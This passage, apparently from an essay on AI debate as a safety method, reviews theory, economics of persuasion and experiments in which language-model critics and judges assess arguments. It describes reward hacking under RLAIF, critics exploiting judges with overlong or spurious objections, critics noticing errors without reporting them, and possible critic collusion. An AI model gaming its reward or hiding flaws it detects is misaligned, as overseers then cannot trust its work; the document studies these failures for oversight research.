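The strongest theoretical case for the claim comes from questions that are too big for the judge to answer alone but that two arguers can narrow down. Irving and colleagues use the example of counting prime numbers, which are the numbers above 1 that are divisible only by 1 and themselves. There are six primes from 1 to 16 (2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13). Suppose Alice claims there are seven. She has to say how many are in each half of the range, and Bob picks the half where he thinks her count is wrong. They repeat this with the half he picked until one number is left.

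| Disputed range | Alice's count | Her counts for the two halves | True counts | Bob picks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–16 | 7 | 4 and 3 | 4 and 2 | 9–16 |
| 9–16 | 3 | 1 and 2 | 1 and 1 | 13–16 |
| 13–16 | 2 | 1 and 1 | 1 and 0 | 15–16 |
| 15–16 | 1 | 1 and 0 | 0 and 0 | 15 |

The judge then checks whether 15 is prime, finds that it is 3 × 5, and declares Bob the winner. If Alice's total is wrong, her count for at least one half must be wrong too, so Bob can pick a false count wherever she puts the error. If she had said six, she could have given the true count at every step, and Bob would have had no false count to pick.

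The judge checks only four additions and one number. For a range up to 2¹⁰⁰, about 1 followed by 30 zeros, the debate takes 100 halvings, but the arguers must count the primes in that range. With the best method Irving and colleagues cite, this takes roughly 2⁵⁰ steps, or about a quadrillion. If Bob could not count primes and had to guess which half was wrong, he would follow the error to the number 15 only once in 16 attempts, and he would almost never succeed over 100 halvings.

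The general theorem covers PSPACE, the class of questions that a computer can answer with a reasonable amount of memory, even if it needs an astronomical amount of time. "Reasonable" here means growing no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. For any such question, we can choose a fast judge so that a debate of reasonable length gives the right answer when both sides play as well as possible.

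A fast judge alone can settle only questions it can answer itself. With a single adviser, it can also settle questions whose answers are easy to check, such as which two numbers multiply to give a third. With two opposed arguers, it can settle everything in PSPACE, including who would win a long board game. Computer scientists believe, but have not proved, that these three groups of questions are different.

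The theorem assumes that both arguers have unlimited computing power and that the judge, whose computing power is limited, never makes a mistake. Irving and colleagues therefore call it an analogy. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, by Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, removes the first assumption for the honest side. If a program can solve a problem in T steps, the honest side needs about T log T steps, or roughly 20 million for a program that takes one million. The honest side is still more likely to win against a liar with unlimited computing power.

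The halving method can also fail when the forecast depends on chance. Suppose the forecast comes from a simulation that draws each day's passenger numbers at random. A dishonest adviser could choose a slightly lucky number for every day of the year. No single day would look wrong, but the yearly total would be very improbable. In some cases the opponent could expose her by pointing to a statistic that should have averaged out but didn't, though Irving and colleagues doubt that such a statistic always exists.

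### Debating a handwritten digit

In the same paper's experiment with handwritten digits, an honest agent and a liar took turns revealing pixels to a judge, a small neural network trained to recognise a digit from a few randomly chosen pixels. The judge made many mistakes. In the main version, the liar had to name the digit it would argue for before either agent revealed a pixel. In a harder version, the liar didn't name a digit beforehand and won if the judge settled on any wrong one.

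| Pixels revealed | Judge's accuracy with random pixels | After debate, liar commits | After debate, no commitment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 59.4% | 88.9% | 74.4% |
| 4 | 48.2% | 85.2% | 59.7% |

With six pixels, debate raised accuracy by 29.5 percentage points when the liar had to commit and by 15.0 when it did not. With four pixels, the gains were 37.0 and 11.5 points. Removing the commitment cut the gain by about half with six pixels and by more than two thirds with four.

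Commitment helps because the honest agent then knows what to refute. If the digit is a 4 and the liar has claimed a 7, the honest agent can use its two or three pixels to show that the picture is not a 7. If the liar hasn't committed to a digit, the honest agent must use them to rule out all nine wrong ones. The official's critic would have the same problem with an adviser who never quite says why the plan is sound and changes her reason whenever someone attacks it.

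The lies that still succeeded were mostly claims that the digit was an 8 or a 9. The agents could reveal only the digit's bright pixels, so an honest agent could not show the dark gap that distinguishes a 5 from an 8. A critic needs to be able to point out what is missing as well as what is there, especially when an adviser misleads by omission.

The experiment is weak evidence about people. The agents planned each move by trying out thousands of continuations on the judge itself, which nobody can do with an official. The judge also had no opinions about the digit, and nobody could distract it with a fluent speech.

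### Parties who can withhold evidence but not invent it

Economists study similar contests as persuasion games, in which interested parties decide what verifiable evidence to show a decision-maker. Milgrom (2008), in *What the Seller Won't Tell You*, gives the example of a furnace salesman with a chart on which one model has the lower lifetime cost. The chart may be accurate, but the buyer doesn't know what other charts the salesman chose not to show.

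In the transit example, suppose a consultant has scored the plan's budget from 1 (poor) to 5 (excellent), with each score equally likely. The adviser has the score and wants the official to think it is high. She can show or withhold the score, but she can't change it.

A trusting official assumes the average score of 3 when the adviser is silent. The adviser therefore shows a 4 or a 5 and withholds a 1 or a 2, so the official overrates a poor budget. A sceptical official reasons that an adviser with a 4 or a 5 would have shown it, so silence means a score from 1 to 3, which averages 2. But then an adviser with a 3 would do better to show it, so silence means a 1 or a 2. An adviser with a 2 would also show it, to avoid being taken for one with a 1. Silence can then only mean a 1, and the sceptical official learns the score without hearing from any opponent.

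An opponent who also has the score and wants the official to think it is low would reveal a score of 1 or 2. Even the trusting official would then learn the right score every time.

Milgrom and Roberts (1986), in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, reached similar but more general conclusions. A decision-maker who understands the parties' motives and knows what evidence to expect may not need competition between them. For one who doesn't, competition is not generally enough, but it can reduce or even remove the need for scepticism if the parties' interests are sufficiently opposed. Gentzkow and Kamenica, economists who later studied competing persuaders, summarise the condition as a requirement that somebody wants the truth known, whatever it is. If the adviser and her opponent both owned shares in the bankrupt builder, neither would mention the bankruptcy, even if they had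 equal access. The zero-sum rule in debate is meant to prevent this.

Evidence may also be missing because nobody found it. Suppose an inspection report on the plan is equally likely to be favourable or unfavourable. The adviser has an 80 per cent chance of having obtained it and the opponent, independently, a 50 per cent chance. Each shows it only if it helps their side. If both are silent, either the report is favourable and the adviser lacks it (10 per cent of all cases), or it is unfavourable and the opponent lacks it (25 per cent). The official should then assume that it is unfavourable, and she will be wrong in 10 per cent of all cases. If she looked for the report herself with a 65 per cent chance of finding it, the average of the other two, she would have to guess in the remaining 35 per cent of cases and would be wrong in half of those, or 17.5 per cent of all cases.

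*Adversarial and Inquisitorial Procedures in Arbitration* (Shin, 1998) shows that opposing parties can be better than an investigating arbitrator even if the arbitrator is on average as well informed as they are. The advantage comes from placing the burden of proof effectively. In the example, the burden falls on the adviser, who is more likely to have the report. If she and the opponent were each 65 per cent likely to have it, the official would learn nothing from silence, and in this simple case the advantage would disappear.

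Somebody also has to look for the evidence. *Advocates* (Dewatripont and Tirole, 1999) argued that it is easier to motivate two advocates than one neutral researcher, and *Sequential Advocacy* (Beniers, Dur and Swank, 2003) explains the reasoning. Suppose a city can build trains, build roads or do nothing, and can tie a researcher's pay only to its decision. A researcher who has found a good case for trains has little reason to look for one for roads, because the two would cancel out and the city would do nothing, just as if he had found neither. Two researchers, each paid if their own project wins, do not have this problem. But if one finds evidence early, the other can at best bring the city back to doing nothing, so *Sequential Advocacy* concludes that the city must pay for that outcome too if it wants the search to continue. A critic with equal access may likewise need a reward for showing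 that the question is undetermined.

Sometimes the parties have more evidence than the judge can read. *Designing Rules for Choosing a Winner in a Debate* (Heckett and Conitzer, 2025) gives the example of a politician who wants to know whether minimum-wage increases have usually gone with higher or lower productivity. Two opposed economists know all 40 past cases, of which 32 support one side and eight support the other. The politician can check only four examples from each economist, and both can easily supply four good ones.

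The politician can still find out who has more evidence by announcing an arbitrary preference, such as for countries with seven letters in their names. The economist with more examples is more likely to have some that fit. One method is to rank every possible set of four examples at random and choose whoever submits the higher-ranked set. The economist with 32 examples can form 35,960 sets and the one with eight can form only 70, so the side with less evidence wins about 0.2 per cent of the time. Heckett and Conitzer also prove that if each side knows what the other could say, the guaranteed error can shrink much faster as the better-supported side's advantage grows. This is another reason why equal access should include access to the opponent's available arguments.

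### Comparing the two standards

Courts face a similar choice between a neutral investigator and two better-informed parties. In *Evidence Production in Adversarial vs. Inquisitorial Regimes*, Kobayashi and Froeb (2000) model a contest between parties as comparing the most favourable evidence each side produces, and a neutral investigator as averaging over a sample. They find that neither system is always better. Four versions of the transit case show that neither standard for misleading arguments is always better either.

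| What the adviser does | Stronger-judge standard | Equal-access standard | Which decides the case | Which is easier to apply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relies on a bridge calculation with an error that only an expert can see | Misleading, because the engineer finds the error | Misleading only if the opponent finds the error and can explain it to the official | Stronger judge | Stronger judge |
| Cites four cities where similar systems worked and omits twelve where they failed | Misleading only if the engineer learns of the twelve | Misleading, because the opponent has the same files | Equal access | Equal access |
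| Hides a bankruptcy that nobody else knows about | Not misleading, because the engineer never hears of it | Misleading, because an opponent with equal access would reveal it | Equal access, in principle | Neither |
| Persuades the official to prefer trains to roads | Depends on whether the engineer's priorities replace hers | Not misleading if she still prefers trains after hearing the case for roads | Equal access | Equal access |

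The table uses the replacement reading of the stronger-judge standard, under which the engineer does not have to convince the official. If he had to, he would find the bridge error as hard to expose as the opponent would. The opponent may still expose it by narrowing the dispute to one line of arithmetic, as Bob did with the number 15. But if the adviser made the mistake honestly, an equally able opponent may make it too.

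In the bankruptcy case, the equal-access standard is right about what an equally informed opponent could expose, but no such opponent exists. The city could come closer to having one by requiring the builder to open its accounts to both sides. If it can't, the official can at least ask for the accounts and treat a refusal as the sceptical official treated silence about the budget score.

The equal-access standard handles the dispute about values more easily because nobody has to decide whose priorities are best. But this also limits what the result can show, since a prejudiced official might remain prejudiced through any debate. Irving and colleagues ask whether debate can move people away from moral views that were wrong to begin with. They suggest choosing questions on which people's unaided answers tend to be biased, then measuring whether the bias shrinks as the debate grows from one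 step to two or three.

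## What experiments with opposing arguers have found

Irving and colleagues left the question of whether lying is harder than refuting a lie to experiments. Since 2022, several teams have compared the verdicts of judges who heard two opposing arguers with those of judges who heard one adviser or nobody. The teams used questions they knew the answers to, so they could count how often an opponent helped or harmed the judge's verdict.

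### Stories the judge could not read

In the earliest experiments, short debates did not make judges more accurate on hard reading-comprehension questions (Parrish et al., 2022, as reported by Carro et al.).

Michael and colleagues got a better result in 2023 with longer debates and skilled debaters, many of them from New York University's debate team. The questions were about science-fiction stories that only the debaters could read. Debaters could write up to 750 characters per turn, including up to 250 of verified quotation. Judges chose the right answer 84 per cent of the time after debates and 74 per cent after consultancy, and the debates were about a third shorter than the consultancies.

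Judges decided when to stop, and the researchers scored each verdict with the formula

score = log₂(p) − 0.05t

Here p is the probability the judge gave to the right answer, and t is the number of times the judge asked for another round. Raising p from 70 to 80 per cent adds about 0.19, so it is worth three extra rounds but not four.

These judges started with almost no opinion, with a first estimate between 45 and 55 per cent in 91 per cent of debates. Their verdicts therefore came from the arguments, which makes this experiment unusually close to the final-verdict test. The verdict after consultancy resembles J(x), and the one after debate resembles V. The match is imperfect, partly because some debates stopped too soon. In a third of the mistaken debate verdicts, the judge had ended the session after one round or right after switching answers, so neither debater could respond to the judge's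 final reasoning.

The researchers traced 46 per cent of the errors in debate to honest debaters who missed an important argument or piece of evidence, and 52 per cent of the errors in consultancy to consultants who obscured the relevant evidence. More skilled arguers should therefore make debate more accurate and consultancy less accurate. Consistent with this, they found no difference between debate and consultancy when GPT-4, then a leading model, did the arguing.

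Experiments with stronger models had a different result. Carro and colleagues report that Khan and colleagues (2024) found that debate helped both human and model judges when the debaters could read a text hidden from the judge, and helped more when the debaters were more persuasive. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) similarly reports that judges were 4 percentage points more accurate with fully trained debaters than with an earlier version of them, but that training consultants did not help.

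The same experiment also had two advisers defend opposite answers without seeing each other's arguments, and judges did nearly as well as in debate. Either the debaters weren't really refuting each other, or the judges gained little from reading the refutations. The official might therefore benefit as much from an independent case against the transit plan as from a reply to the adviser. Both count as criticism under the definition, which doesn't require the critic to address what the adviser said. But the result makes these experiments weaker evidence that lies are easy to refute.

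### Without a hidden text

Debaters who can read a text hidden from the judge have something useful to tell the judge, and they can prove it with verified quotations. Kenton and colleagues (2024) removed this advantage from some of their tasks. According to Carro and colleagues' summary, debate on those tasks did not consistently beat judges answering alone, and it could lower accuracy when the judge was much weaker than the debaters or was the same model.

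*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* identifies a possible reason. It tested five pairings of models on programming problems and visual puzzles where the judge could see all the information. A critic improved the judge's ability to tell right solutions from wrong ones by 7 to 16 points on a standard score in three pairings, but not in the other two. Critics helped when they could classify solutions better than a judge who had read only the opening argument, and the judge checked their claims instead of repeating them. A critic that is good at solving problems may therefore still be poor at finding mistakes in others' solutions.

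### People who already had an opinion

Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, studied how people judge claims about COVID-19, a subject on which they already disagreed. Half of the 68 participants held mainstream views about COVID-19 and half held sceptical ones. They judged factual claims, such as whether homemade cloth masks block less than surgical masks, before and after questioning one or two AI advisers over three rounds.

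| Judges | Before debate | After debate | Before consultancy | After consultancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 63.2% | 70.1% | 61.4% | 60.0% |
| Mainstream views | 64.2% | 71.1% | 63.4% | 55.9% |
| Sceptical views | 62.0% | 69.0% | 59.3% | 64.3% |

Debate led to more accurate verdicts than consultancy overall, but most of the advantage came from people with mainstream views. Among sceptics, the difference in final verdicts was small enough to be due to chance. In the published version, Rahman and colleagues also cover claims about climate change and put debate's advantage at 4 to 10 per cent.

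Carro and colleagues studied subjects on which people had weaker opinions, such as nuclear fusion and images of black holes. They collected 507 judgments from people in five conditions. Each debater made three statements of at most 100 words. On supersonic aircraft, for example, one debater correctly argued that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s, while the other argued that the government had only funded exploratory research and then given up.

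In the main debate condition, 92 people went from 41.3 to 57.6 per cent correct. In consultancy, where people heard from a single adviser, 80 people went from 51.3 to 48.8 per cent, a change that could easily be due to chance. Their average confidence still rose from 57 to 73 out of 100.

The gain in the main debate condition may overstate what debate usually does, because that group happened to start well below half. Another 232 people read debates of the same kind, and as a group they went from 51.3 to 59.1 per cent before discussing them with others. In the main comparison, the final verdicts after debate and consultancy differ by only nine points, which is not conclusive with groups this small.

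In a further condition, 89 people read a debate on one question and then answered a different question about the same subject. For example, someone who read about the ban on supersonic flights might have to say whether an accident in 2000 involved a commercial flight or a test flight. Participants answered the new question correctly 58.4 per cent of the time, compared with 50.6 per cent for the original question before reading the debate. This is weak evidence that a correction spreads to related beliefs, since the result could be due to chance.

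### Reversals in each direction

The definition requires two separate rates, how often people give up a right answer (a) and how often they give up a wrong one (b), but average accuracy combines them. Both rates can be calculated from the two teams' published percentages.

| Experiment | Right answers given up (a) | Wrong answers given up (b) |
|---|---|---|
| Science and technology, main debate condition | 4 of 38 (11%) | 19 of 54 (35%) |
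| Science and technology, debate before discussion | 21 of 119 (18%) | 39 of 113 (35%) |
| Science and technology, consultancy | 18 of 41 (44%) | 16 of 39 (41%) |
| COVID-19, debate | 43 of 283 (15%) | 74 of 165 (45%) |
| COVID-19, consultancy | 85 of 275 (31%) | 79 of 173 (46%) |

People kept more of their right answers after debate than after consultancy, presumably because somebody was there to defend those answers, but debate did not correct more of the wrong ones. In both studies, people were two to three times as likely to give up a wrong answer as a right one after debate, so a change of mind was evidence that the original answer had been wrong. After consultancy on science and technology, a change of mind provided no such evidence.

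The COVID-19 study also gives the most direct measurement of how often one unanswered critic changes a judge's answer. Rahman and colleagues report that when the lone adviser opposed the judge's first answer, 75 per cent of judges who had been wrong switched, as did 51 per cent of those who had been right. If a single reversal were enough to call a judge's original reasons misleading, the reasons for about half of the right answers would be called misleading. When both sides could speak, only 15 per cent of judges who had been right switched, which supports letting the arguer reply, as the final-verdict test does.

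People who were unsure at first most needed the protection of an opposing arguer. Among those who had the right answer but whose confidence was at most 40 out of 100, 41 per cent abandoned it after consultancy and 12 per cent after debate. An opponent may also protect firmly held false beliefs. Among people who were wrong and very confident, consultancy corrected 42 per cent and debate 33 per cent, though this difference could be due to chance.

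These rates have the same limitation as the persuasion experiments. In both studies, the first answer was an opinion the person held before the session, whereas the definition starts from the verdict that a particular argument produced.

### Language models as judges

Developers who want to use debate on millions of outputs will probably need models as judges. Carro and colleagues showed the same debates to several models. The table gives results for five of them when they had no special instructions about what to believe.

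| Judge | Right before | Right after | Right answers given up | Wrong answers given up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8% | 90.4% | 2 of 168 | 13 of 30 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% | 0 of 184 | 6 of 14 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% | 11 of 180 | 10 of 16 |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.8% | 11 of 171 | 8 of 27 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% | 17 of 162 | 5 of 28 |

Only GPT-5.2's improvement was statistically significant, and Claude Sonnet 4's decline was not. Consultancy lowered Claude's accuracy by about as much as debate did.

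All five models abandoned a larger share of their wrong answers than of their right ones, yet three became less accurate because they had started with so many right answers. The share of wrong answers Claude abandoned is uncertain because it started with only 28 wrong answers.

Smaller models did worse. Gemma-3-4B fell from 72.3 to 47.5 per cent. The order of the arguments also mattered. Llama-3.1-8B was right 83 per cent of the time when the argument for the true statement came first and 42 per cent when it came second. Since the content was the same in both orders, a reversal by such a judge may provide little evidence about the argument.

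Carro and colleagues suggest that debate helps most when it gives the judge new information. The larger models probably knew most of these facts already. To create mistakes for debate to correct, the researchers instructed some judges to hold a false belief about the subject. Under this instruction, debate raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy from 3.5 to 20.2 per cent but lowered GPT-5.2's from 16.7 to 5.6 per cent. The instructions also told the judges to revise their view if the reasons were strong enough, so these figures may partly measure how each model resolved the conflict between the two instructions.

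Rahman and colleagues found a more favourable result when the judges were models imitating people of different backgrounds and beliefs. After debate, these judges were right 78.5 per cent of the time, compared with 70.1 per cent for human judges and 69.8 per cent for a model that was not imitating anyone. The two studies used different questions and models, so it is hard to say which feature explains the difference in results.

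### Panels of judges

A panel might reduce the effect of one judge's weaknesses. Carro and colleagues grouped people's verdicts into threes after the fact. With majority voting, accuracy rose from 43.1 per cent before the debate to 62.5 per cent after it. With more weight given to confident judges, it rose from 45.8 to 65.3 per cent, the highest final accuracy of any method they tried with people.

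When people discussed a debate for three to ten minutes after reading it, their accuracy went from 63.0 to 62.2 per cent, while their average confidence rose from 66 to 71. Talking to colleagues could therefore make the official surer of her verdict on the plan without making the verdict more likely to be right.

Voting did little to improve the accuracy of panels of three copies of Claude Sonnet 4, and requiring the panels to agree reduced it from 49.0 to 44.0 per cent. The researchers had instructed two judges on each panel to hold one belief and the third the opposite. The pressure to conform usually fell on the minority judge, whether or not that judge was right. The table shows how often minority judges switched sides in discussions where agreement was optional.

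| Panel | Correct minority switched | Mistaken minority switched |
|---|---|---|
| Three copies of one model | 25.8% | 17.7% |
| Seven copies of one model | 16.5% | 8.6% |
| Three varied judges | 18.7% | 25.8% |
| Seven varied judges | 11.1% | 27.8% |

In the uniform panels, correct minorities gave way more often than mistaken ones. This would count against the claim that lies are harder to defend, but the gap in the three-judge panels could be due to chance. In the varied panels, mistaken minorities gave way more often, and with seven judges the contrast between varied and uniform panels was statistically significant. Discussion also raised the accuracy of the varied seven-judge panels from 58.3 to 64.3 per cent. The researchers varied both the models and the personal backgrounds the models were told to adopt, so the results don't show which kind of variety helped.

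Judges who change their minds during such a discussion may be responding more to the number of judges on each side than to the quality of their arguments. If a panel sets the standard for what counts as a misleading argument, its members should therefore vote before they hear one another's views.

### Training arguers to win

Most of these experiments used debaters that had not been trained to win. A debater trained to win might discover tricks that an untrained one would not try. Training on a judge's approval can lead to reward hacking, in which a model's reward rises while its work gets worse.

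*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* compares training with and without a critic. RLAIF, reinforcement learning from AI feedback, uses an AI judge's ratings as the reward. A model from Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash family solved mathematics problems, and a weaker model that received no training judged the solutions. Without a critic, the judge saw only the solution. In debate, the solver model also wrote a critique, and the judge read both. If the judge accepted the solution in six votes out of eight, the solver received a reward of 0.75 and the critic 0.25.

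The researchers knew the correct answers but used them only to measure the results. Without a critic, the solver's reward kept rising while its accuracy fell and the judge got worse at telling right answers from wrong ones. Adding a critic kept the judge's performance stable for much longer, and the solver kept most of its gains. The best accuracy on new problems was 74.7 per cent with debate and 72.6 per cent without it. Training on the correct answers reached 77.3 per cent, so debate closed about 45 per cent of the gap between training without debate and training on the answers. The stability matters more than the two-point gain, because a developer without the answers would not know when to stop training.

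The benefit depended on limiting the length of critiques. In early trials without a word limit, critiques kept getting longer, and the critic won on almost every problem by exploiting the judge's preference for length. Limits of up to 150 words prevented this but also cut some useful explanation. An even weaker judge was easier to exploit, but letting the solver answer the critique offset this.

According to the same paper, Wells and colleagues (2026) had less success in a similar experiment. The solver's accuracy rose, so the debate was useful for training. But the critic learned to exploit the judge with spurious criticisms, and the problem got worse during training. The debate would have been useless for identifying misleading arguments, because correct solutions would have failed the one-reply test too.

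A critic may not need much training. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* cites work by Gould and colleagues (2026), who imitated training by generating several outputs and keeping the best. Adding a critic improved accuracy, but optimising the critic as well as the solver improved it little further.

### From averages to a particular argument

Suppose officials judging plans make mistakes at the rates found in the experiment with hidden stories. Of 100 who hear one adviser, 26 get the answer wrong, and of another 100 who hear a debate, 16 do. The opponent seems to have prevented about ten mistakes, but the totals don't show which advisers misled their officials. Some of the 26 might have kept their wrong verdict whatever a critic said, and some of the 74 who were right might have changed their minds after hearing the other side.

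To test whether one adviser's talk is misleading, researchers would have to present it to many similar officials. Some would judge the plan right after the talk, and others would first hear a full exchange between the adviser and a critic. If 80 per cent of the first group called the plan sound and only 30 per cent of the second group did, the talk would have misled officials of this kind. None of the experiments here reports this comparison for individual arguments. Making it would require many judges for each argument, and these studies usually spread their judges over many questions.

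Researchers could run such a test without knowing whether the plan is sound, but to interpret the result they would have to assume that debate favours the truth on such questions too. The debaters in these studies could quote a story or cite a published fact, while an honest critic of a forecast of passenger numbers 20 years from now has much less evidence to cite.

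## How the definition depends on an honest and able critic

The definition refers to what a competent critic could do, but anyone who applies it has to rely on an actual critic. Suppose the city hires one to review the adviser's talk, and she reports that she has no objection. The talk may be fine, or she may have failed to expose what is misleading in it. She could also wrongly object to a talk that is fine.

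| How the critic fails | In the transit example | Resulting error |
|---|---|---|
| She misses the flaw | She runs out of time before page 143 | A misleading argument passes |
| She shares the arguer's blind spot | She learned to count passengers at the adviser's old firm | A misleading argument passes |
| She notices a problem but does not report it | The forecast looks too high to her, but she can't say why | A misleading argument passes |
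| She colludes | She hopes the builder will hire her | A misleading argument passes |
| She invents a flaw | She says the forecast counts commuters twice when it does not | The official rejects a sound argument |

If the critic invents a flaw, the adviser can reply to it. In the other four failures the critic raises no objection, so there is nothing to reply to and the official can't tell these failures apart.

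### What a critic's silence is worth

Let m be the chance that an argument is misleading before the critic has looked at it. The critic objects to a misleading argument with probability d and to a sound one with probability f. If she raises no objection, Bayes' rule gives the new chance that the argument is misleading:

m(1 − d) / [m(1 − d) + (1 − m)(1 − f)]

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* gives real figures for these rates. In that study of programming problems and visual puzzles, an AI model proposed a solution, then acted as critic and agreed or disagreed with it. On the puzzles, Claude Opus 4.6 as critic rejected 23 of its 47 wrong solutions and two of its 72 right ones.

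If we treat a wrong solution as a misleading argument, m is 39.5 per cent, d is 49 per cent and f is 3 per cent. The chance that a solution was wrong although the critic approved it is therefore

(0.395 × 0.51) / (0.395 × 0.51 + 0.605 × 0.97) ≈ 0.26

The critic's approval lowered the chance of a mistake from 39.5 to 26 per cent. If the critic had rejected 95 per cent of wrong solutions, its approval would have lowered the chance to about 3 per cent. If it had rejected right and wrong solutions equally often, its approval would not have changed the chance at all. How much a critic's silence counts as evidence depends on how likely the critic was to object to a mistake.

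The same calculation for all five critics in the study gives these results.

| Critic and task | Wrong solutions rejected | Right solutions rejected | Share wrong before review | Share wrong among those approved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, puzzles | 78% | 1% | 37.5% | 12% |
| Qwen3.5-122B, programming | 73% | 5% | 26.4% | 9% |
| Qwen3.5-35B, programming | 63% | 16% | 34.9% | 19% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, puzzles | 49% | 3% | 39.5% | 26% |
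| gpt-oss-120B, programming | 47% | 4% | 32.4% | 21% |

These are averages over many problems. An adviser who knows that the critic never reads footnotes can put the weak assumption in a footnote, where d is close to zero. The official then learns nothing about that assumption from the critic's silence, however good the critic's average record is.

### When a critic helped the judge

The next table compares debate with consultancy for the study's five pairings. In this version of consultancy, the proposer defended its own solution. The gains are calculated from a score that weights the judge's accuracy on right and wrong solutions equally. The last two columns show how often the judge did its own checking before reaching a correct verdict.

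| Debaters and judge | Gain from debate (points) | Checked, consultancy | Checked, debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | 15.7 | 100% | 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | 14.0 | 88% | 91% |
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | 14.0 | 99% | 98% |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | 1.4 | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | −0.2 | 67% | 53% |

The first three gains are statistically significant, although the larger Qwen judge's gain fell to 7.3 points when the researchers simplified its instructions. In the other two pairings, the critic had no real advantage over a judge that had read only the solution. One critic was slightly worse and the other was 0.7 points better. With only five pairings, the condition that the critic must outperform the judge is plausible but needs further testing.

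The gpt-oss judge also did much less checking when a critic was present. In one case, the critic correctly pointed out that a program failed when the input was zero. The judge described a special case for zero that the program did not contain, and approved the program with 99 per cent confidence.

Where debate helped, the judge scored within three points of the critic. The judge had in effect acquired the critic's ability, and probably many of its mistakes. When the researchers replaced the Qwen3.5-35B judge with the 122B model, the gain from debate shrank from 14.0 to 3.3 points, because the larger judge did nearly as well without a critic. A critic therefore seems most useful to a weak judge, which is also the least able to notice when the critic is wrong.

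### Checking the sums within the arguer's framing

Critics in the study mostly erred by approving wrong solutions. In 85 to 100 per cent of the wrong approvals that the researchers reviewed, the critic had checked the solution against the proposer's account of the problem instead of the problem itself. When critics were right, they had redone the work in 95 to 100 per cent of cases. These percentages are rough, because one AI model sorted the transcripts and no person checked its labels.

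In a pilot with mathematics problems, for example, the proposer adopted one reading of a question about giving candy to 25 students and answered 300. The critic checked the reasoning and arithmetic within that reading and approved the answer, but the official answer was different. The transit critic would make the same mistake if she confirmed that the passenger columns add up correctly but never asked whether two of them list the same people.

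Exposure to earlier drafts may have a similar effect. *ProofCouncil* (2026) describes an AI system for open mathematical problems. On one problem, a critic that had seen the earlier history accepted seven versions of an incomplete proof, while one that had not seen it rejected all seven. The city could likewise have its critic read the plan and write down her own view before she hears the adviser.

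### Flaws that models notice but do not report

Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, studied whether models can detect flaws that they don't report. They trained models to summarise texts, to say whether a summary was flawed, and to describe the flaw. They then chose between pairs of summaries using either the model's own rating of whether each summary was flawed or its written criticism, with a person judging whether the criticism was valid and how serious the flaw was. If using the ratings leads to better choices than using the criticisms, the model may be detecting flaws that it can't or doesn't describe.

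The ratings did better for summaries and a type of logic puzzle, while the written criticisms did better for addition and reading comprehension. For summaries, the gap did not shrink as models got larger, but unreported flaws may not explain all of it. Saunders and colleagues note that a model might recognise a particular writer's style and guess that this writer often makes mistakes, which would give it good grounds for suspicion but no specific flaw to report.

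*Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) describes a clearer, more recent case. Researchers inserted mistakes into models' written reasoning, and the models could still give the right final answer without ever mentioning the mistake, so someone reading the reasoning would have had no warning of it. The researchers also found a pattern of internal activity linked to this silent correction, and could control how well the models detected errors by adjusting it. Developers might eventually use such patterns to find out when a critic has noticed an error but not reported it.

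### Invented flaws

*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) describes CriticGPT, a model trained to find mistakes in computer code. CriticGPT caught more planted bugs than paid human reviewers did, but it also reported more bugs that did not exist. The reviewers had a median of five years' experience with the programming language and spent about 50 minutes on each piece of code.

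A critic that lists more problems is more likely to include the real one, but also more likely to include a false one. McAleese and colleagues could adjust how many problems CriticGPT listed, but they did not know what balance would be best for training. Teams of a human and CriticGPT caught about as many bugs as CriticGPT alone and invented fewer, partly because the humans deleted some of its comments.

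The researchers also ran the critic on ChatGPT answers that one person had already rated "flawless". When the critic reported a problem, a second reviewer who read its criticism marked the answer down substantially in 24 per cent of cases. Second reviewers who saw no criticism gave similarly poor ratings to only 6 per cent of "flawless" answers. The first person's approval was therefore weaker evidence than it seemed, although the criticisms may have led some reviewers to rate answers too low.

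Newer critics still invent flaws. *Reviewer Capability Governs Rejection Targeting, Not Repair Skill* (2026) describes a reviewer that rejected the correct answer to a geometry problem, 17. The model that had solved the problem then changed its answer to 7. In the weak-judges study, critics rejected more correct solutions in programming than in puzzles. The researchers suggest that a false account of what a program does is easier to make plausible to a judge who cannot run it. One critic left out a step while tracing a correct program, and when the proposer pointed this out, the critic repeated the faulty trace.

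Invented flaws also waste the time of the people who have to check them. According to *Refute-or-Promote* (2026), the software project curl closed its reward programme for security reports after AI-generated reports pushed the share of confirmed reports below 5 per cent. When so few objections are valid, an official may reasonably stop reading them, and will then accept the next misleading argument even if somebody objects to it.

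### Shared blind spots

A critic that is a copy of the arguer meets the equal-access standard, but it is likely to miss whatever the original missed.

Different models also make many of the same mistakes. On questions with three wrong options, two models that both err would agree a third of the time if they chose among those options at random. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports substantially more agreement than that, especially between models from the same developer or with the same architecture. More accurate models also had more errors in common, so a city that used the two best models as critics might find that they miss many of the same flaws.

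We can express this loss of independence as a number of votes. If k judges' errors have an average correlation of ρ, they provide about as much information as

k / [1 + (k − 1)ρ]

independent judges. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.39 among nine AI judges, which makes them worth 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39), or about 2.2 independent judges. With the same correlation, no number of extra judges would be worth more than 1/0.39, or about 2.6. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, whereas independent judges would all have been wrong on fewer than one. Agreement doesn't remove the problem. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), a unanimous vote by ten judges was worth about 3.5 independent votes.

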